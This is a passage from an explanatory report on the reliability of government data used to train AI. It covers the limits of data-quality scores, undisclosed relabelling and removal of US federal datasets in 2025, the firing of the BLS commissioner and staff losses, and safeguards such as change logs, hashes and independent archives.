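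### What a readiness score can't measure

AIKosh calculates a data quality score from the file a contributor uploads. As with a Croissant file, this lets software check the format but not whether the values are true.

Suppose the invented city uploads its table of 10,000 fraud investigations, 41 percent of which found a violation. If investigators had changed 300 more outcomes from 0 to 1 to meet their target, the table would be just as complete and tidy, and the new violation rate of 44 percent would look no more suspicious. China's old air pollution readings might also have scored well, since they were daily numbers in a plausible range.

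A score based on completeness could reward the worse record. If nobody asked about language, an office that enters 0 would score higher than one that leaves the field blank. Once an agency's reputation depends on the score, its staff have a reason to fill blanks with guesses. A better score would give separate results for format and accuracy, with the date and outcome of the last independent check. Many datasets would have no accuracy result, which would be useful for a developer to know.

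The UK government accepts that the right format isn't enough to make data ready for AI. The Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) argues that even good data isn't ready if people understand or manage it poorly. The service examined the National Archives' legal data, including the skills and leadership of the staff who look after it, and judged it close to ready. Laws are an unusually easy case, though, because users want to know the official text itself, while a fraud record is only evidence of what someone did.

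### Withdrawn and relabelled data in the United States

A government that curates data can also withdraw, relabel or delay accurate records. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use the word "sex" instead of "gender" and to remove material that promotes "gender ideology". Over the next few weeks, agencies took down thousands of datasets and web pages.

*Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government* (Freilich, Price and Kesselheim, 2025) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) removed 203 of its 1,519 online datasets between 21 January and 11 February. One of them, a county-level file on deaths from heart disease, returned ten days later with "gender" changed to "sex". An index of communities' vulnerability to disasters came back only after a court order.

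Most of the removed material has returned, according to *Disappearing Federal Data* (2025), a review by the American health policy organisation KFF. Some restored pages have a government notice that includes the words "This page does not reflect reality". The government uses the notice to object to the pages' treatment of gender, but developers cannot tell from it which numbers, if any, are wrong.

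Unannounced changes to a file are harder to notice than a missing file. *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025) describes a file on veterans' use of health care that had not changed since 2022. On 5 March 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs renamed the file's "gender" column "sex", but its change log was still empty on 1 May.

A study compared the descriptions of 232 health datasets with earlier copies in the Internet Archive. Agencies had substantially altered 114 of the descriptions and disclosed the change in only 15, according to figures from the study quoted in *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (Mather, 2025). In 106 of the 114, agencies had changed "gender" to "sex". Most changes affected column headings or categories and not just the surrounding text.

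Some of the edits were probably harmless. In a quarter of the altered datasets, the old version had used both words for the same data, so the change made the description more consistent, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (2025). The comparison covered only words, so it provides no evidence that agencies falsified any figures. It also left out datasets without an archived copy, which may have been edited differently.

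Where a survey had asked about gender, however, the new label is wrong. For most people the two answers are the same, so a model of the whole population would hardly change, but a model meant to predict the health of transgender patients could be badly wrong. This is the reverse of a category change, because the name changes while the values stay the same.

Other information is no longer available at all. KFF found that a federal agency had deleted data on sexual orientation and gender identity from its records of community health centres, going back to 2016. Developers can't reproduce a model trained on the deleted data by retraining it on the current file. The Agriculture Department also announced that it would cancel its surveys of food insecurity, which the government had measured since the 1980s. Food aid records can't replace these surveys because they leave out hungry households that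 get no aid.

### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produces the US figures on employment and inflation. On 1 August 2025 it reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming without evidence that the numbers were rigged. The bureau routinely revises its estimates. The commissioner does not help produce them and sees them only shortly before release, according to the American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025).

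Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as its next commissioner, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. A longtime deputy ran the bureau for a year. On 7 August 2026, the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had worked at the bureau since 2015 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). He took office four days later (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner*).

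Mutikani notes that there has been no evidence of manipulation. The bureau kept reporting bad news, including job losses in some months. Hours before the vote on Matsumoto, it published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing. This is fairly good evidence that the staff didn't give in to pressure, since frightened staff would be most tempted to soften those figures.

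So far, lost capacity has done more visible damage to the Bureau of Labor Statistics than interference has. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 stopped the bureau from collecting data for October's unemployment rate, the first such gap in its history. Tight budgets also led it to collect fewer consumer prices and drop about 350 producer price indexes. At the start of 2026, more than a third of its senior positions were vacant.

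Other agencies have similar problems. Nextgov's *Federal statistical system needs help to meet its ‘basic mission’* (2025) reports that most of the 13 main federal statistical agencies lost 20 to 30 percent of their staff after fiscal year 2024, and that the National Center for Education Statistics dismissed all but three employees. The American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) still found far fewer staff, less purchasing power and significant gaps in leadership. Some who left presumably knew things about the data that nobody had written down.

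### The case for releasing data quickly

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wants the US government to release much more of its data. Its paper *The Data Crunch* (2026) argues that leading AI companies have used up much of the easily accessible data and that copyright lawsuits make the rest riskier to use. The chip shortage shaped the last five years of AI competition but may matter less in the next five, which would make data a more important advantage. The government already owns a great deal of data. The foundation proposes a "U.S. Data Accelerator", through which agencies and private partners would prepare federal data for AI and open it to developers.

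Delaying a release can leave problems in the data unnoticed. The Open Data Institute noticed the outdated crime dataset only because it was public. But a quick release without quality information spreads any mistakes in the data, and the agency can't recall the copies or the models trained on them. Simperl also wants more public data for AI, but asks governments to document its limitations and possible biases, which AI systems can otherwise amplify.

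The foundation does want agencies to make data ready for AI before developers use it, so the risk depends on what "ready" means. If it means only a convenient format, the accelerator would be fast but risky for records such as arrests or benefit investigations, and much safer for weather measurements, which other instruments can check. Good documentation also needs experienced staff, and the statistical agencies have just lost many of theirs.

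### Safeguards

A law can protect the people who produce government statistics. US law already requires statistical agencies to be objective, but it gives the BLS commissioner a four-year term "unless sooner removed", so the president could dismiss McEntarfer without proving misconduct. Congress could allow removal only for serious wrongdoing, but this would not protect the bureau's budget or its other employees. The administration plans to reduce job protections for about 50,000 federal workers, and Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, told Reuters that statisticians might be among them.

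Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change in data or methods, and that the bureau will announce it in advance, along with the supporting research. That is a good rule for any agency that supplies training data, but a later commissioner could drop it unless it becomes law. Protecting the independence of a national statistician also does little for the administrative records that police forces and benefits offices produce themselves, because a minister can still press those offices for more favorable numbers.

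Outside auditors can check both kinds of data if they have access to the original records and the right to publish their findings. Britain's statistics regulator showed that this can work when it withdrew accreditation from police crime figures. In the United States, the administration disbanded the boards that advised the BLS and the Commerce Department on economic data. Those boards had given outside experts a regular chance to ask about methods, though they were not auditors.

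A public change log is cheaper, but it depends on staff to fill it in, and the one at Veterans Affairs is empty. Software can help by calculating a *hash*, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one character of a file. An outside group that stores the hash can detect a later edit without keeping the whole file. The group won't learn what changed or why, so the agency still has to explain. AIKosh keeps earlier versions and has contributors give a reason when they ask to delete a dataset. A developer who has already trained a model on the dataset would need to see that reason too.

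China's state-supervised data exchanges also keep detailed logs of transactions. Hoffman points out that these logs let the government track who trades data, and that the exchanges must hand data to the security services on request. Users can't use the logs to monitor officials unless they can read them.

Independent copies are the best protection against deletion. After the removals in 2025, volunteers, universities and newsrooms rushed to save federal data. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab has released more than 311,000 datasets, and the Data Rescue Project keeps a list of what various groups have saved. DataLumos, an archive run by a consortium of over 800 academic institutions and research organisations, accepts files from the public. Freilich and Kesselheim could detect the altered datasets only because the Internet Archive had older versions. They recommend independent archives, alternatives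 in other countries, and more openness from the agencies.

Archives can save public tables but usually not the confidential records behind them. An old copy may also contain an honest mistake that the agency has since corrected, so a developer needs to compare the versions before choosing one. An archive also can't replace data that the government never collected, such as the unemployment rate for October 2025.
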